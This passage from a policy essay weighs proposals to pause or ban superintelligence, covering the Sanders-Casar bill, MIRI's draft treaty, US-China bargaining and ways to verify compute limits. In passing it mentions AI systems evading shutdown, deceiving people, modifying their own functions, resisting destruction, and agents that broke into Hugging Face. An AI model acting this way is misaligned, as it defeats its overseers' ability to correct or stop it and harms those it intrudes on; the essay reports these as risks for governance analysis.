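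The pause could end before anyone has learned anything new about safety, because its length depends on how long it takes to hire officials and write rules. A president who disliked the law could end the pause early by filling the department quickly and approving weak rules, while one who liked it could prolong the pause for years by leaving a few posts empty. Congress could reduce this problem by defining "fully staffed" and setting minimum standards for the rules.

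The pause's threshold of 10²⁵ operations matches the EU's and is a tenth of California's. By the usual formula, a model with 130 billion parameters trained on 13 trillion tokens would just cross it. The pause would therefore affect many developers behind the frontier, but not small companies that build ordinary products on existing models.

Roll Call reports that once the pause ended, companies would have to submit plans before developing an advanced model and get final approval before releasing it to the public. These two checks would make this a true licensing system. Sanders and Casar add in their September 3 summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, that the department would monitor frontier systems at every stage. It would also supervise the removal of dangerous abilities, such as evading a shutdown command, and the destruction of any existing superintelligence, although a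 system that met the bill's definition might be able to prevent its own destruction.

People who broke the law could go to prison for up to 20 years, which the sponsors compare to existing penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. Companies would face the "corporate death penalty", which usually means forced dissolution. These penalties are much harsher than the $1 million fines in state AI laws, and they might deter an executive who would treat a fine as a business expense. But a long prison sentence makes a vague definition more dangerous, because people need to know in advance what counts as a crime.

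Some people at the leading laboratories support the bill. *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (Cappelletti, 2026) quotes Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a safety researcher at OpenAI, who thinks superintelligence could turn out extremely well or extremely badly and that nobody should gamble on it. Swante Scholz, a software engineer at Google DeepMind who spoke only for himself, considers an existential catastrophe the most likely outcome of the current path.

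Casar has acknowledged that some people, including some in the industry, object to a mandatory American pause without an international agreement. The bill would make such an agreement US policy, but American companies would have to stop first. Sanders cites Ronald Reagan's nuclear treaty with Mikhail Gorbachev as a model for the agreement.

The bill had no number when its sponsors unveiled it, and Cappelletti thought it was unlikely to pass a Republican-controlled Congress that had struggled to agree on much weaker rules. It has not become law, and if it does not pass before this Congress ends on January 3, 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it in the next one.

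### Testing the definition

The sponsors had already narrowed their definition. The September 3 version covered systems that "match or exceed" human abilities across a broad range of domains, or that someone could easily modify to do so. Models on sale at the time arguably met that description. The later version is stricter, covering only systems that outperform people in most domains or tasks, but it still leaves much undefined.

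| System | Does it beat people in most domains? | Could it disempower humanity? |
|---|---|---|
| Proves theorems that defeat mathematicians, but misreads everyday scenes | Probably not, unless each branch of mathematics counts as a domain | Probably not |
| Beats the average adult at most desk work, but not the best specialists | Yes, if the average adult is the standard | Unclear |
| Designs deadly viruses and does nothing else | No | Not alone, since a person would have to make the virus |
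| Thousands of ordinary agents working together | Depends on whether they count as one system | Possibly |

The mathematician in the first row resembles today's best models, which do groundbreaking mathematics but still make mistakes about what they see. Whether such a model is legal depends on how the regulator divides up abilities. If mathematics, law and vision are one domain each, the model outperforms humans in some domains but not in others. If the regulator instead lists thousands of tasks, the answer depends on how many come from mathematics and how many from daily life. The regulator would need a fixed list, and companies would lobby over every item on it.

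The threshold also depends on which humans the model has to outperform. The average adult speaks one or two languages and cannot write software, so a good chatbot may already outperform that person at most tasks on a screen. Outperforming the best specialist in each field is much harder. The Future of Life Institute's statement avoids this ambiguity by describing superintelligence as AI that significantly outperforms all humans at essentially all cognitive tasks. That wording is clearer, but a model could become dangerous long before it met that definition.

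The virus designer shows why a ban on superintelligence cannot replace rules on particular dangers, although the bill partly addresses such systems. Roll Call reports that Casar highlighted a ban on "superintelligence precursor characteristics", which include helping to design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, deceiving people, and modifying the system's own functions. Read strictly, the ban could outlaw most current models, because they sometimes deceive people. Stan instead presents self-modification as a warning sign, and a duty to monitor for it would be a much weaker rule than a ban. A court would need to know which rule Congress intended before sending anyone to prison.

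Developers learn what a model can do only after building it, and nobody can safely test whether a system could destroy humanity. A workable ban therefore has to forbid something that people can measure before a model is built.

### The draft treaty, article by article

MIRI's draft treaty would ban large training runs instead of waiting to see what they produce. Its first article would commit countries not to develop superintelligence and to prevent anyone within their borders from doing so. They would also have to avoid activities that materially advance towards it, because nobody knows where the danger begins.

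Article II defines superintelligence as AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. On its own, this definition would be as hard to test as the bill's. But under the article, governments must also assume that any unauthorised development beyond the treaty's limits is an attempt to build superintelligence, so an inspector only has to show that somebody broke the limits.

Article III sets up an Executive Council, which at first consists of the United States and China, and a technical body led by a director-general. Both governments must agree before the council acts, and either can veto the technical body's decisions. In an emergency the director-general can change a threshold immediately, but the change expires after 30 days unless the council approves it. Other countries could join the council later. Scher and colleagues justify this arrangement on the grounds that these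 two countries lead in AI, but it would give two rivals control over research in every other country.

Article IV limits training according to the number of operations:

| Training run | Rule |
|---|---|
| Up to 10²² operations | No approval needed |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ | Approval and monitoring, with approved techniques only |
| More than 10²⁴ | Forbidden |
| More than 10²³ of further training on a model that predates the treaty | Forbidden |

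The upper limit is a tenth of the threshold in the Sanders and Casar bill. Training a model with about 41 billion parameters on 4.1 trillion tokens would reach the upper limit. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model from 2024, took about three times as much compute to train. People could keep using existing models above the limit, but developers could not improve them much.

In the middle band, developers would have to report the code, the data and the expected computation before training began. American and Chinese inspectors would both have to be on site and approve the run in writing, so a Chinese official could stop an American university from training a medium-sized model, and vice versa. The technical body could pause a run that showed worrying abilities. It could also exempt safety tests and specialised systems, including some above the upper limit.

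Article V would require any cluster of chips more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100s to be moved to a declared site that inspectors could visit. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the rule would affect few private individuals. Countries would have 120 days to find, list and move their clusters, and would then have to update the list at least every 90 days. They would have to give 14 days' notice before transferring chips and could destroy them only under supervision.

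The limit on chips helps enforce the limit on training. Sixteen H100s running at full speed would take about a week to do 10²² operations but about two years to do 10²⁴. Someone with a small undeclared cluster could therefore train a harmless model quickly but would need years to train one that broke the ban.

The remaining articles close gaps in the first five. Inspectors would track new chips from the factory and check whether chips were being used to train new models or only to run existing ones. Article VIII restricts research on better algorithms, and Article IX provides ways to check compliance, such as interviewing researchers and protecting whistleblowers. Under Article X, countries would pool information and could demand an inspection of a suspicious site. Article XI provides a way to settle disputes before anyone resorts to the "protective actions" in Article XII.

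The treaty would ultimately rely on those actions against a country that refused to stop. Governments would begin with diplomacy and sanctions, but could then disrupt the project by other means. According to the proposal, gathering chips in known places makes them easier to disable, so sabotage or even an air strike seems possible. Either would be very dangerous against a country with nuclear weapons, and is hard to imagine against China or the United States.

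The restrictions are meant to last until AI development is no longer catastrophically dangerous, potentially for decades. Scher and colleagues suggest that before the restrictions are lifted, researchers should have several years' success solving alignment problems and broadly agree that their methods work. Governments would also need strong controls on misuse and a single AI project under global monitoring. These conditions partly answer the objection that nobody can prove a technology completely safe, because they require a good record rather than proof. But that record would come from weaker systems and might not show whether the methods would work on superintelligence.

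The vetoes could also keep the ban in place after most scientists wanted to lift it, since either Washington or Beijing could refuse to raise the thresholds. Or the treaty could end too early. The proposal acknowledges that leaders might one day have to choose between letting a secret project build superintelligence first and abandoning the ban to build it themselves.

### The pile-up of computing power

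A common objection to any pause is that chips would keep piling up while training stopped. When the pause ended, companies could use all of them at once, and AI might improve in a sudden jump. Altman made a related argument in 2023, when he thought that developing advanced AI sooner would leave less spare computing power for a rapid takeoff. (His later efforts to finance a huge expansion of chip production sat awkwardly with this.)

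If a pause stopped only training, the first model trained afterward could be a large jump from the last one before it. Suppose companies triple their computing power every year and, as Scher and colleagues estimate from past trends, better algorithms cut the operations needed for a given ability by two-thirds each year. After a two-year pause, a company would have nine times the computing power and need only a ninth as many operations for the same ability, so its next model could in effect be trained with 81 times as much computation. Without the pause, the company would have reached the same point through several smaller models, and researchers could have studied each one.

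But the size of the jump depends on what else stops. If algorithm research also stopped, the factor would fall from 81 to nine, and if nobody added chips either, there would be no jump. This is a good reason to prefer MIRI's draft, which restricts research, to a pause on training only. Slotkin's halt on new data centres would also help, as would the one Sanders proposed in the U.S. Senate in March 2026 in the *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act*. A training ban alone might slow chip purchases, because companies buy many of their chips to develop new models, though they would still want more to serve customers.

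Governments could also raise the limit gradually when the pause ended. If they let the largest permitted training run triple every six months, an 81-fold increase would take two years. But officials would have to hold back powerful companies, and perhaps other countries, just when everybody was preparing to race again. Governments would be much more likely to end the pause safely if they had used it to build a competent inspectorate.

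Large stocks of chips are also a danger during a ban, because a country that broke the treaty could use them to build superintelligence before others could stop it. If governments dismantled the chips and the factories that make them, a country that cheated might need a decade or more to start again. Scher and colleagues chose not to propose this because they wanted people to keep the benefits of current AI. Their treaty therefore gives the world less time to react to a violation.

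### The power to enforce a ban

Critics also worry that a government could use the powers needed to stop superintelligence to abuse its citizens. Under MIRI's draft, officials would know where nearly all powerful AI chips were, read the code and data for medium-sized training runs, and question scientists about their work. Some research that is now legal would become a crime. An authoritarian government could use these powers to find dissidents' data or prosecute a professor it disliked, and a democratic government might be tempted to do the same.

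The ban on research is the hardest part of the treaty to defend, and Scher and colleagues say they are not excited about it. They include it because the rest of the treaty would stop working without it. If algorithms kept improving threefold each year, a model that takes 10²⁴ operations to train today would need only 10²² in a little over four years, and anyone could train it without permission. Governments would have to lower the thresholds repeatedly until they were monitoring home computers, which Scher and colleagues consider wrong and perhaps impossible. They would rather restrict the thousands or tens of thousands of people who can do the research than monitor everybody.

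This resembles Narayanan and Kapoor's warning that restrictions on AI development would need ever harsher enforcement. MIRI's researchers agree that enforcement would otherwise have to get harsher, but think a narrow research ban could prevent this. That seems optimistic, because the ban would have to cover useful work on efficiency and every promising alternative to today's methods, and hold in every country for decades. If an important discovery leaked, it could not be made secret again.

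Their stronger reply is that racing to superintelligence could concentrate power far more than a ban would. They argue that on the current path, between one and ten people might control the most powerful technology in history, with little public oversight, so anyone who fears tyranny would have reason to support the ban. This reply works well if superintelligence is close and its makers could control it. If it is decades away, people would live under the ban's new powers long before the danger was near. If its makers could not control it, the argument for a ban would rest on the risk of extinction instead of tyranny.

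Governments already inspect nuclear plants, control exports and keep some nuclear research secret, so none of these powers would be wholly new. Scher and colleagues suggest limiting the powers through narrow legal authority, transparency and shared international control. In a democracy, lawmakers could add independent courts and have the powers expire on a set date unless they renew them. Who would restrain the Executive Council is less clear, since the two governments on it would write the rules and most of the world would have no vote.

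## Whether rival countries would keep to a limit

The most common objection to all these limits is that China would not stop. Bessent made it at a Breitbart event on September 8, 2026, arguing that America could not pause "because the Chinese won't pause". According to Axios, he said that if China pulled ahead on AI, "then nothing else matters".

Taken literally, this is an objection to the United States stopping alone. To count against an agreement with China as well, it has to combine three claims:

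1. China wants to race, so it would refuse a limit or break it.
2. China could catch up while the United States held back.
3. Nobody could check whether China was complying.

How much each claim matters depends on the limit. A 30-day licensing review would use up little of any lead a country has over its rivals, whereas a moratorium of several years could use up all of it.

### A game with two players

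An example with invented numbers shows why two countries might race even if both would rather not. Each country chooses either restraint or racing, and a higher number means a better result.

| | China restrains itself | China races |
|---|---|---|
| **US restrains itself** | 3 each | US 0, China 4 |
| **US races** | US 4, China 0 | 1 each |

The United States and China both prefer mutual restraint to a race. But each gains one point by racing, whatever the other does (4 instead of 3 if the other holds back, 1 instead of 0 if it races). So both race and get 1 point each, instead of the 3 each would get from mutual restraint. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

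Now suppose the countries sign an agreement, and a country that races gets caught with probability p and pays a penalty s. Racing against a restrained partner then pays 4 − p × s on average, while restraint pays 3. Restraint is stable when:

p × s ≥ 1

A penalty of 2 is enough to deter cheating if inspectors catch half of it, and a penalty of 10 is enough if they catch a tenth. Imperfect inspections can therefore support an agreement if the penalty is severe. But the penalty has to come before the race is over. If a country could build superintelligence before anyone noticed, it might be too powerful to punish, and the penalty would be close to zero.

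Suppose instead that racing alone is worth only 2 because the winner might lose control of its own AI. Mutual restraint is then stable without any penalty, since a country whose rival restrains itself gets 3 by doing the same and only 2 by racing. But a race is also stable, because a country that expects its rival to race still gets 1 by racing and 0 by restraining itself. If q is the probability that the rival will restrain itself, restraint is worth 3q on average and racing is worth 2q + (1 − q), or 1 + q. Restraint is better only when q is more than one half. In this version, verification mainly serves to reassure each country that the other has stopped.

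American officials talk as if they were in the first game. Trump said in September that "whoever wins AI, wins", according to ABC News' *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO’s call to curb China's AI development* (2026). If both governments came to believe that the winner could lose control of its AI, an agreement would need much less enforcement. Their scientists therefore have good reason to share evidence about the risk, even while neither country is willing to slow down.

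### What China says and does

China's public statements mostly support Bessent. Two days after Amodei's September essay, the foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun called for the "open and inclusive development of AI", as reported in Xinhua's *Fear-mongering will only hamper efforts toward sound global AI governance* (2026). The state-run Global Times called the essay a "Cold War playbook" for AI.

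However, China was responding to an unattractive offer. Amodei wanted China to cooperate on slowing down while the United States kept advanced chips from it, and he warned that a Chinese lead would gravely endanger the world. Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society Policy Institute told the Associated Press that Beijing would naturally ask what cooperation on safety looks like when one side restricts the other's computing power. This reaction doesn't show how China would respond to an offer of equal limits, which Washington has not made.

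Chinese leaders acknowledge some of the danger. The head of the Ministry of State Security has called for faster work on a system to manage AI security risks. At his September summit with Trump, Xi said that AI must develop under human control, according to *China, US to open AI ‘comm channel’* (2026). These remarks are general, but Xi sounded more concerned than Trump, who has repeatedly dismissed the idea that AI threatens humanity.

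Trump told CBS in an interview released in early November that he didn't "mind guardrails" but feared they would put America in "a deep second position". *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026) reports that he added that China had no such restrictions. He was wrong about deployment, because since August 2023 China has required its companies to pass a security assessment and register their algorithms before offering the public a generative AI service that could influence public opinion. No American federal law requires as much of companies that offer chatbots.

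Trump is closer to the truth about development. The Chinese rules are largely about political content, do not cap training, and exempt models that a company builds or uses without offering them to the public. But they show that Beijing can make its AI companies wait for permission, so the main uncertainty is whether it would want to.

### The September summit and the hotline

Bessent's position softened within days. On September 16 he said that the United States was open to discussing "shared risks" with China (Curi and Caputo, 2026, *Scoop*). Trump and Xi met in Washington the following week and agreed to set up a regular dialogue on AI's risks and benefits, which was to meet by November, and a communication channel for AI incidents (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*).

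Neither measure limits what anyone may build. Berkowitz notes that the White House did not explain which incidents would be serious enough for the channel or what the two governments would have to tell each other. In November Bessent said the countries would exchange practices for testing advanced models before release, and that he expected each to alert the other to serious incidents. He made no commitment to slow AI development.

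The channel could still prevent a crisis. If agents like OpenAI's had broken into a Chinese bank instead of Hugging Face, Beijing could easily have mistaken the break-in for an attack by the American government, and a quick call might have prevented retaliation. The two countries also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications, and analysts thought the new working groups could keep disputes from escalating, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026).

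The channel could also build some of the trust needed in the second game. It would be a good sign if one government reported an embarrassing accident before the other discovered it. "The Chinese won't pause" fairly describes China's current policy, but nobody has tested whether China would refuse a mutual limit.

### How long the American lead is

Scher and colleagues estimated in 2025 that an American pause would gain six months. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, found in early 2026 that Chinese models had trailed the American frontier by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of four to 14 months.

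These estimates rely on models that outsiders can test, and companies keep some of their best work private. In September, for example, OpenAI revealed that an unreleased model had solved one of the seven Millennium Prize problems, a set of famous problems in mathematics. The US lead may therefore be longer than estimated, though Chinese companies could be holding models back too.

Six months is a short lead compared with most of the proposed delays. The AI Futures Project expects even a waiting period of 60 to 90 days to delay progress by 3.5 to 5 months, which would use up most of that lead if China kept going at full speed.

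But if the leader paused, a country six months behind would not necessarily overtake it in the seventh month. Some Chinese developers train their models on the answers of American ones, a method called distillation. In September three American security agencies accused them of doing this in "aggressive, malicious" ways, and Bessent raised it with Congress, according to *Bessent says US needs more open-source AI models to compete with China* (Revell, 2026). China's commerce ministry called the accusations groundless and said that many AI companies use distillation. Copying helps a follower catch up much more than it helps it pass the leader. If American companies stopped releasing better models, their Chinese competitors would have less to copy, so an American pause would probably slow China somewhat too.

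### Whether slowing down at home is enough

Amodei and the AI Futures Project disagree about how much the United States can achieve without China's cooperation. Amodei thinks coordinated pacing could provide the extra year or two he hopes for without giving up America's lead, but he also wants an agreement with China. Lifland takes Amodei's November essay to imply that a domestic slowdown could make the risk very small, though he admits that Amodei doesn't say so explicitly. Lifland thinks many years are necessary, which is far longer than the American lead, so he concludes that the United States would probably need an international agreement.

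Some arithmetic shows what each view requires. Suppose American companies would reach dangerous capabilities in two years at full speed, and China, six months behind, would take 30 months at the same speed. If the United States delayed by a year, it would take 36 months. To stay ahead, it would need China to move at less than 30/36, or 83%, of full American speed. The table repeats the calculation for other delays, and for dangerous capabilities that are only one year away at full speed.

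| American delay | China's maximum speed, if danger is two years away | If danger is one year away |
|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 100% | 100% |
| 1 year | 83% | 75% |
| 2 years | 63% | 50% |
| 5 years | 36% | 25% |

Amodei's year or two is possible if something slows China by a sixth to a half. Five years would require slowing it by roughly two-thirds or more, which seems unrealistic without China's consent. So if Lifland is right about how long the safety work will take, he is also right that the United States cannot do it alone. He and Amodei disagree about China largely because they disagree about how hard it is to align AI.

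### Export controls as a way to buy time

The main tool for slowing China is America's restrictions on selling it advanced chips and the machines that make them. Tarun Chhabra, who leads Anthropic's national security policy, told the Senate in December 2025 that access to these was the most significant controllable factor in whether China could close the gap (Chhabra (2025)). Anthropic partly credits export controls for the democracies' large lead in computing power. The company has a commercial interest in hindering its Chinese competitors, but CSIS's *Countering China’s Challenge to American AI Leadership* also considers the controls effective, saying it is possible, perhaps likely, that without them China would have built the first cluster of a million AI chips. It quotes a Tencent executive, Wang Qi, who in 2025 called the shortage of chips and computing resources the company's "most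 severe problem".

The controls have exceptions, however. Under conditions set in early 2026, the government can license chip sales to China as long as total shipments stay below 50% of equivalent shipments to American users. The seller must also identify the final users and prevent unauthorised remote access. But the Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (2026) says it is structurally very difficult to verify what buyers inside China intend to do with the chips.

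Capping chip sales to China at 50% of sales to American customers would not slow China very much. At the cap, American customers would get twice as many of the chips, but if algorithms improve threefold each year, a twofold advantage in computing power is worth less than eight months of progress.

Critics argue that strict controls encourage other countries to develop competing technology that may end up better than America's. CSIS's *Anthropic and the Export Control Dilemma* describes their alternative of selling American technology so widely that it becomes the global standard. Chinese commentators also expect new restrictions to push their companies towards self-sufficiency, according to Asia Times (2026). This objection is stronger if dangerous AI is many years away. Controls that hold China back for three years could be very useful if the danger arrives in two, but much less so if it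 arrives in 15 and China has built its own chip industry by then.

Export controls also make an agreement harder to reach, because China sees them as an attempt to contain it. But the United States could offer to sell China more chips as China accepted inspections, with the new chips going only to sites that inspectors could visit. Amodei, by contrast, wants to keep the controls while negotiating.

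### Checking that a rival complies

Even if China and the United States were both willing to keep to a limit, each would suspect the other of cheating. Scher and colleagues think inspectors could check a limit on training because frontier models need thousands of expensive, specialised chips that few companies can make. They would combine several methods of inspection, since no single method catches every violation.

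| Method | What it can detect | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Chip registry | Chips that left a factory but never reached a declared site | Chips sold before the registry began, or made in secret |
| Data-centre inspection | Hidden chips or altered equipment at a known site | Sites that nobody has found |
| Power monitoring | Large undeclared sites, and signs of training at known ones | Small clusters, and sites next to other heavy users of electricity |
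| Network monitoring | Traffic typical of large training runs | Training that needs little communication between machines |
| Checks on declared runs | False claims about what a run did | Runs on undeclared chips |
| Whistleblowers and interviews | Secret projects and forbidden research | Small, loyal teams, and people too frightened to talk |

A registry would record each chip's serial number, owner and location from the factory onwards. It has to be nearly complete, because even a small share of the world's chips can do a lot of computation. If it covered 99% of ten million chips, 100,000 would be missing. At 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second each, those chips could together reach the draft treaty's limit of 10²⁴ operations in seven hours and California's threshold for a frontier model, 10²⁶, in about a month. Scher and colleagues therefore want governments to find existing chips as well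 as track new ones.

Inspectors at a data centre would compare the chips with the registry and look for extra equipment. Some researchers hope that chips will eventually report on their own use, which would make visits less frequent. But an owner could refuse to install the necessary software, and a determined person might tamper with the chips. Scher and colleagues therefore think inspectors would need continuous physical access at first.

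Power use is difficult to hide at a large site. With servers and cooling, 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips draw roughly 140 megawatts, about as much as 100,000 American homes. Inspectors could look for this in electricity records, and satellites could spot the cooling equipment. At a known data centre, power use may also show what the chips are doing. In a large training run, thousands of chips often work and pause in step, so power use rises and falls regularly. It varies less regularly when the chips are serving customers. A company could disguise the training pattern by giving the chips pointless work during the pauses.

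A network tap, which copies the data passing through a cable, can help show whether chips are training a model or serving customers. Chips that train a model together must repeatedly combine their results, which produces heavy traffic between machines. Serving customers usually produces much less. Reinforcement learning is harder to recognise because the model spends much of its time generating answers, as it does for customers. Developers are also looking for ways to train with less communication between machines, which would make this check less reliable.

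### Repeating part of a training run

The most precise check is to repeat parts of the training run. Yonadav Shavit's *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (2023) describes one version. During training, a company would save its code, its data and regular snapshots of the model. It would also give inspectors a digital fingerprint of these records as it made them, so that it could not change them later without being noticed. The inspectors would pick parts of the run at random, repeat them on chips they trust, and compare the results. They would have to allow for tiny differences, because chips do not always round numbers in the same way.

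Inspectors would not have to repeat much. If a company falsified a fraction f of the run and inspectors checked n parts of it, their chance of catching at least one false part would be:

p = 1 − (1 − f)ⁿ

If 1% of the run were false, 100 checks would catch the company 63% of the time, and 300 would catch it 95% of the time. In the first game, a penalty only slightly larger than 1 would then be enough to deter cheating. But the checks cover only runs the company declared, so repeating those runs would not reveal a model trained on secret chips.

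Engineers have begun testing some of these tools. Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China* describes a pilot that combines network taps with recomputation on a single rack of chips. Amodo is also working on memory wipes, which are meant to prove that a machine has no room left for a hidden program. Another firm, Lucid Computing, is running a testbed in which a government-funded team tries to defeat the checks and publishes its results, including the failures. Both firms stand to gain if governments adopt the technology. A pilot on one rack also doesn't show that the checks would work in a data centre with 100,000 chips.

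Amodo lists three claims that such systems might eventually prove, each of which would help enforce a different limit. Proof that chips are only running existing models would support a moratorium on training. Proof that a company is using a particular approved model would support a waiting period, and proof that a training run follows agreed code and data would support the monitored training in MIRI's draft treaty. The systems are supposed to prove these claims without revealing the model or customers' data, since neither country would want to show its rival how its best AI works.

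### Finding what machines cannot

Engineers working on a secret training run could reveal it even if no instrument detected it. The interviews and whistleblower protections in MIRI's draft treaty are feasible because so few people have the skills such a project needs. But a Chinese engineer who told foreigners about a secret state project would risk prosecution for espionage, and an American working on a classified project who disclosed it would also face prison. Intelligence agencies would probably matter more than formal whistleblower programmes.

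Combining detection methods helps, but less than it would if they failed independently. Three independent methods, each with a 50% chance of catching a secret project, would together have an 87.5% chance of catching it. But a government could defeat several methods at once by hiding a data centre in a military base with its own power station and hand-picked staff.

Current verification methods could probably catch a very large violation before it finishes, if both governments cooperate and inspectors get permanent access, but they could not rule out a small secret project. Whether this is acceptable depends on how much a small project could achieve.

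### Downloadable models and small clusters

Once a company has published an open-weight model, no agreement can recall it, and both China and the United States are encouraging the release of more. Xi promotes China as a pioneer of open-source AI, and Bessent told Congress that America needs more open models of its own to compete.

The best answer is that a limit would restrict the next generation of models. A model has to be trained before anyone can publish it, and only a few companies and governments have the chips to train one at the frontier. Existing models would remain available, but their underlying abilities would improve much more slowly, and defenders could use the time to strengthen their systems. Running a model also takes chips, so a small group could download one and ask it for help with a crime but would struggle to run hundreds of thousands of agents at once. This answer depends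 on imposing the limit before someone publishes a model too dangerous to leave in circulation.

Small clusters could also undermine a limit, but more slowly. Today, the 16 H100s that the draft treaty would allow outside monitored sites would need two years to reach the treaty's training limit. But if algorithms improved threefold each year, the same chips could train an equally capable model in eight months starting a year from now, and in less than a month starting three years from now. A single discovery could have a similar effect. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the necessary computation by a factor of 7.2. Someone could also connect many small clusters over the internet, though slow connections would waste much of their computing power.

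To be useful, a limit has to keep unmonitored projects well behind the frontier long enough for researchers to make progress on safety, but it doesn't have to stop every small group forever. Scher and colleagues estimate that an agreement between the United States and China alone, without enforcement elsewhere, would last perhaps a couple of years before another country caught up. That is still about four times as long as they think the United States would gain by pausing alone.

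## Whether technologies have been restrained before

Technological determinists believe that countries always end up building any technology powerful enough to be worth having. If they are right, even a limit on AI that inspectors could check would fail, and campaigns for limits may affect who builds it first, but not whether someone does.

### The determinist argument

*The future of AI is already written* (Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil, 2025) compares humanity to a stream that reaches the valley floor whatever barriers people put in its way. All three authors work at Mechanize, a company that wants to automate every job, and the essay ends by inviting software engineers to apply. They have an interest in the conclusion, but their argument is still worth answering.

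Barnett and colleagues start from the fact that inventions depend on earlier ones. Nobody could build a telescope before people had learned to grind lenses. Once the prerequisites exist, someone usually makes the invention soon, and often several people make it independently. In 1886 Charles Martin Hall in the United States and Paul Héroult in France found the same way to smelt aluminium. Ten years earlier, lawyers for Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray filed papers for almost identical telephones on the same day. Barnett and colleagues think AI follows this pattern. By their estimate, enough computing power to train a model like GPT-4 first became available around 2020, and OpenAI trained GPT-4 two years later.

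They also argue that bans on very useful technologies fail. Britain outlawed the export of industrial machinery in the early 19th century, but smugglers took the designs abroad and rival industries grew in Europe and America. In the 1990s the US government classified strong encryption as a munition, and its restrictions collapsed within five years as the software spread over the internet. Some countries have given up nuclear power, but they could burn coal or gas instead. Nuclear weapons have no such substitute, and many countries built them. AI could raise productivity in nearly every industry, so Barnett and colleagues expect any country that refuses it to fall far behind.

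The examples of simultaneous invention show that individual inventors are replaceable, but not that societies cannot refuse an invention, because nobody was trying to stop Hall or Héroult. As a counterexample, the entrepreneur Luke Drago points out in *Technocalvinism* that the Aztecs put wheels on toys but never built carts, even though they used slaves to carry goods. He also complains that nobody could prove the determinists wrong, because if a society declines a technology, they can always say that it wasn't useful enough or that it will arrive later. The AI researcher Jan Kulveit objects that determinists ignore the possibility that humanity will become better at acting together, though Kulveit accepts that it is not very coordinated now.

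Barnett and colleagues also concede that governments may be able to delay a technology or regulate its use. Licensing, pacing and a moratorium require only delay or regulation. Their argument mainly weakens the case for a permanent prohibition.

### Valuable technologies that people declined

In *Let's think about slowing down AI* (2022), Katja Grace, co-founder of the research group AI Impacts, writes that most possible technologies never get built. Many are useless, but she also lists valuable ones that people have held back over safety or ethics. For example, American regulators banned human trials of strep A vaccines from the 1970s to the 2000s, although the bacteria were killing about 500,000 people a year worldwide.

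She also doubts that economic forces are as strong as determinists think. Alexander Fleming noticed in 1928 that a mould killed bacteria, but nobody made a serious effort to turn it into a drug until 1939, even though bacterial illnesses killed about 300,000 Americans in 1930 alone. Penicillin shows that a very valuable invention can sit unused for a decade even when nobody is holding it back.

Grace adds that a sufficiently dangerous AI has no value even to the people who build it. In her example, two players each own ten units of wealth. Building AI costs one unit, and a player who builds it alone takes everything the other has. But if anyone builds it, there is a probability d that both lose everything. A player who builds alone can therefore expect to gain:

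−1 + 10(1 − d) − 10d = 9 − 20d

If d is above 45%, this is less than zero, the payoff from mutual restraint. If the rival is building anyway, building is still the better choice until d reaches 90%. So below 45% both players race, between 45% and 90% each should copy the other, and above 90% neither has any reason to build. The payoffs are invented, but they show that the incentive to build, which determinists tend to treat as fixed, depends on how dangerous people believe the technology is.

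AI Impacts has looked at three valuable technologies in more detail: nuclear power, vaccine trials that deliberately infect volunteers, and geoengineering, which would cool the planet by reflecting sunlight. AI Impacts' *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?* estimates that geoengineering could bring benefits of $1 trillion to $10 trillion a year, for a cost of $1 billion to $10 billion, but opposition from scientists and campaigners has prevented even small experiments. The main weakness of these examples, as AI Impacts admits, is that no single company or country could have kept most of the benefit. AI companies, by contrast, can charge for the benefits of their technology.

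Matthijs Maas, who studies AI governance, has collected about 160 possible cases of technologies being delayed, restrained or abandoned. They include Edward Teller's idea for a bomb hundreds of thousands of times as powerful as the one dropped on Hiroshima. Maas thinks the record should make people slightly more optimistic about restraining AI. But he notes that restraint was often easier because the technology would have taken a long time to develop and earned nothing along the way. Companies can sell each generation of AI.

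### Seven attempts

The table compares six well-known attempts at restraint with the failed American controls on encryption.

| Technology | Who asked | What they wanted to stop | Who enforced it | How long it held | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recombinant DNA | Leading biologists | Two kinds of experiment | Other scientists, then research funders | July 1974 to February 1975, followed by safety rules | A short delay |
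| Human cloning | Governments, churches and scientists | Births of cloned children | National authorities | Since the late 1990s | Small so far |
| Heritable gene editing | Scientists, then governments | Pregnancies from edited embryos | National authorities | Broken in 2018 | A possible way to prevent inherited disease |
| Nuclear weapons | Governments and protesters | Tests, and new nuclear states | Inspectors, allies and sanctions | Partly, since 1963 | Reliance on allies for protection |
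| Ozone-depleting chemicals | Scientists, then governments | Production | Governments, partly through trade | Since 1987, with some cheating | New chemicals and equipment |
| Mirror-image bacteria | Biologists | Their creation | Mainly other scientists so far | Since 2024 | Possible industrial uses |
| Strong encryption | The US government | Exports | Export officials | A few years | Weaker security for foreign users |

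### Biologists who stopped their own work

By 1973 biologists could join genes from different species and copy them in bacteria, a technique called recombinant DNA. Some worried that a common gut bacterium might pick up cancer-causing genes from a virus and escape. In July 1974 Paul Berg, a Stanford biochemist, and ten colleagues published a letter asking scientists to stop two kinds of experiment. One gave bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make toxins. The other joined DNA from animal viruses to DNA that can copy itself in bacteria.

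Many scientists protested the pause on some recombinant DNA experiments, but all of them complied, according to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*. In February 1975 about 150 scientists met at Asilomar in California and agreed to replace the pause with safety rules. The most dangerous permitted experiments would need airlocks and protective clothing, and some would need bacteria so weak that only one in 100 million could survive outside the laboratory. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funded most of the research, could withhold money from anyone who broke the rules. The NIH relaxed the rules as experience showed the danger was small.

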